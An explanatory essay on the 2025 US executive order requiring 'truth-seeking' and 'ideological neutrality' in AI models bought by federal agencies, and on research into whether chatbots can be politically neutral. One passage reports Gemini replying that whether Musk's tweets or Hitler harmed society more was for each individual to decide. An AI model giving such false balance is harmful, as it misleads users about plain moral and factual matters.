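In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which made "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" conditions for selling language models to federal agencies. Under the order, a truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not distort its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, the order's main example being diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

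The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on applying the order in December 2025, relying mostly on contracts and documentation. Vendors must supply documents such as their acceptable use rules and a description of the model, and agencies must give users a way to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, so the principles should now be appearing in vendors' contracts. The principles do not apply to products the same companies sell to the public.

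The order's two principles are easily compatible on the question of car-free streets, where a truthful answer leaves the decision to people's priorities. They can conflict where the evidence supports one party's position, because an answer that reports the evidence will look partisan to the other party. Hall, writing before the guidance came out, objected that the administration had not said how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to keep the policy from becoming government censorship. Requiring documents means officials don't have to rule on individual answers, but it leaves the companies largely responsible for measuring bias.

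The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further, because it excludes slant that nobody planned. Westwood and his colleagues found a slant in nearly every model, including those of companies that say they want none, and much of it may come unintentionally from training text and raters' preferences. Disclosure also has limits, since an agency that had read xAI's published prompts in early July 2025 would not have seen the line that xAI later blamed for Grok's behaviour.

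### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

The Hoover Institution reports that several speakers at one of its workshops thought complete neutrality would be hard to achieve because building a model involves so many subjective decisions. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which models tended to reflect the outlook of the companies and countries that built them.

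Framing is the hardest of these decisions to avoid. One of OpenAI's test questions, which OpenAI classes as mildly conservative, asks about the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico. People dispute whether the border is open. A model that lists the costs without comment repeats the user's description and so accepts it, while one that questions the description may seem to dismiss the user's view, which OpenAI counts as a fault. Similarly, "expanding car-free streets" and "banning cars from more streets" can describe the same plan, and no third phrase is sure to satisfy both sides.

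Hall adds that neutrality tends to favour the status quo. If a chatbot tells everyone there are good arguments on both sides, those who want a change lose more than those who don't, because the existing arrangement continues unless people are persuaded to change it. He also points to the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Critics said that broadcasters responded by avoiding such issues. Something similar may happen with chatbots. In OvertonBench, the models that people judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, though the evidence was weak.

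These objections show that every answer involves choices, but answers can still differ in how slanted they are, as the death-penalty answers from Google and Alibaba clearly did. Hall accepts that a contested question of values has no objectively unbiased answer and proposes comparing answers with one another instead. In his data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality than answers that leaned their own way. If people with opposite politics agree that one answer is fairer than another, a company can move towards the fairer one without defining perfect neutrality.

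But this makes neutrality depend on who is judging. The raters were American, and an answer about health insurance that seems moderate to them might look extreme in a country where the state pays for most care. Westwood calls political neutrality "a moving target" because people's perceptions depend on their own ideology and the topic. A company that follows those perceptions would have to keep measuring them in every country where it has users.

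A chatbot would also have to recognize when to stop following instructions to be neutral. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Google soon corrected that answer, but the general problem is harder to fix. Hall wants companies to document when a model defaults to neutrality, when it states a conclusion based on the evidence, and how they checked that it can tell these cases apart.

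Companies could offer several models with declared leanings instead of a single neutral one. Hall sees an advantage in this, since no company would then dictate values to everyone, but worries that people would choose models that tell them what they already believe. OpenAI has taken a more limited step. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* says that users can adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it their own instructions, and that these controls do not change the facts. That promise is easier to make about tone than about politics, because people who agree on every fact may still object to which ones an answer mentions first.
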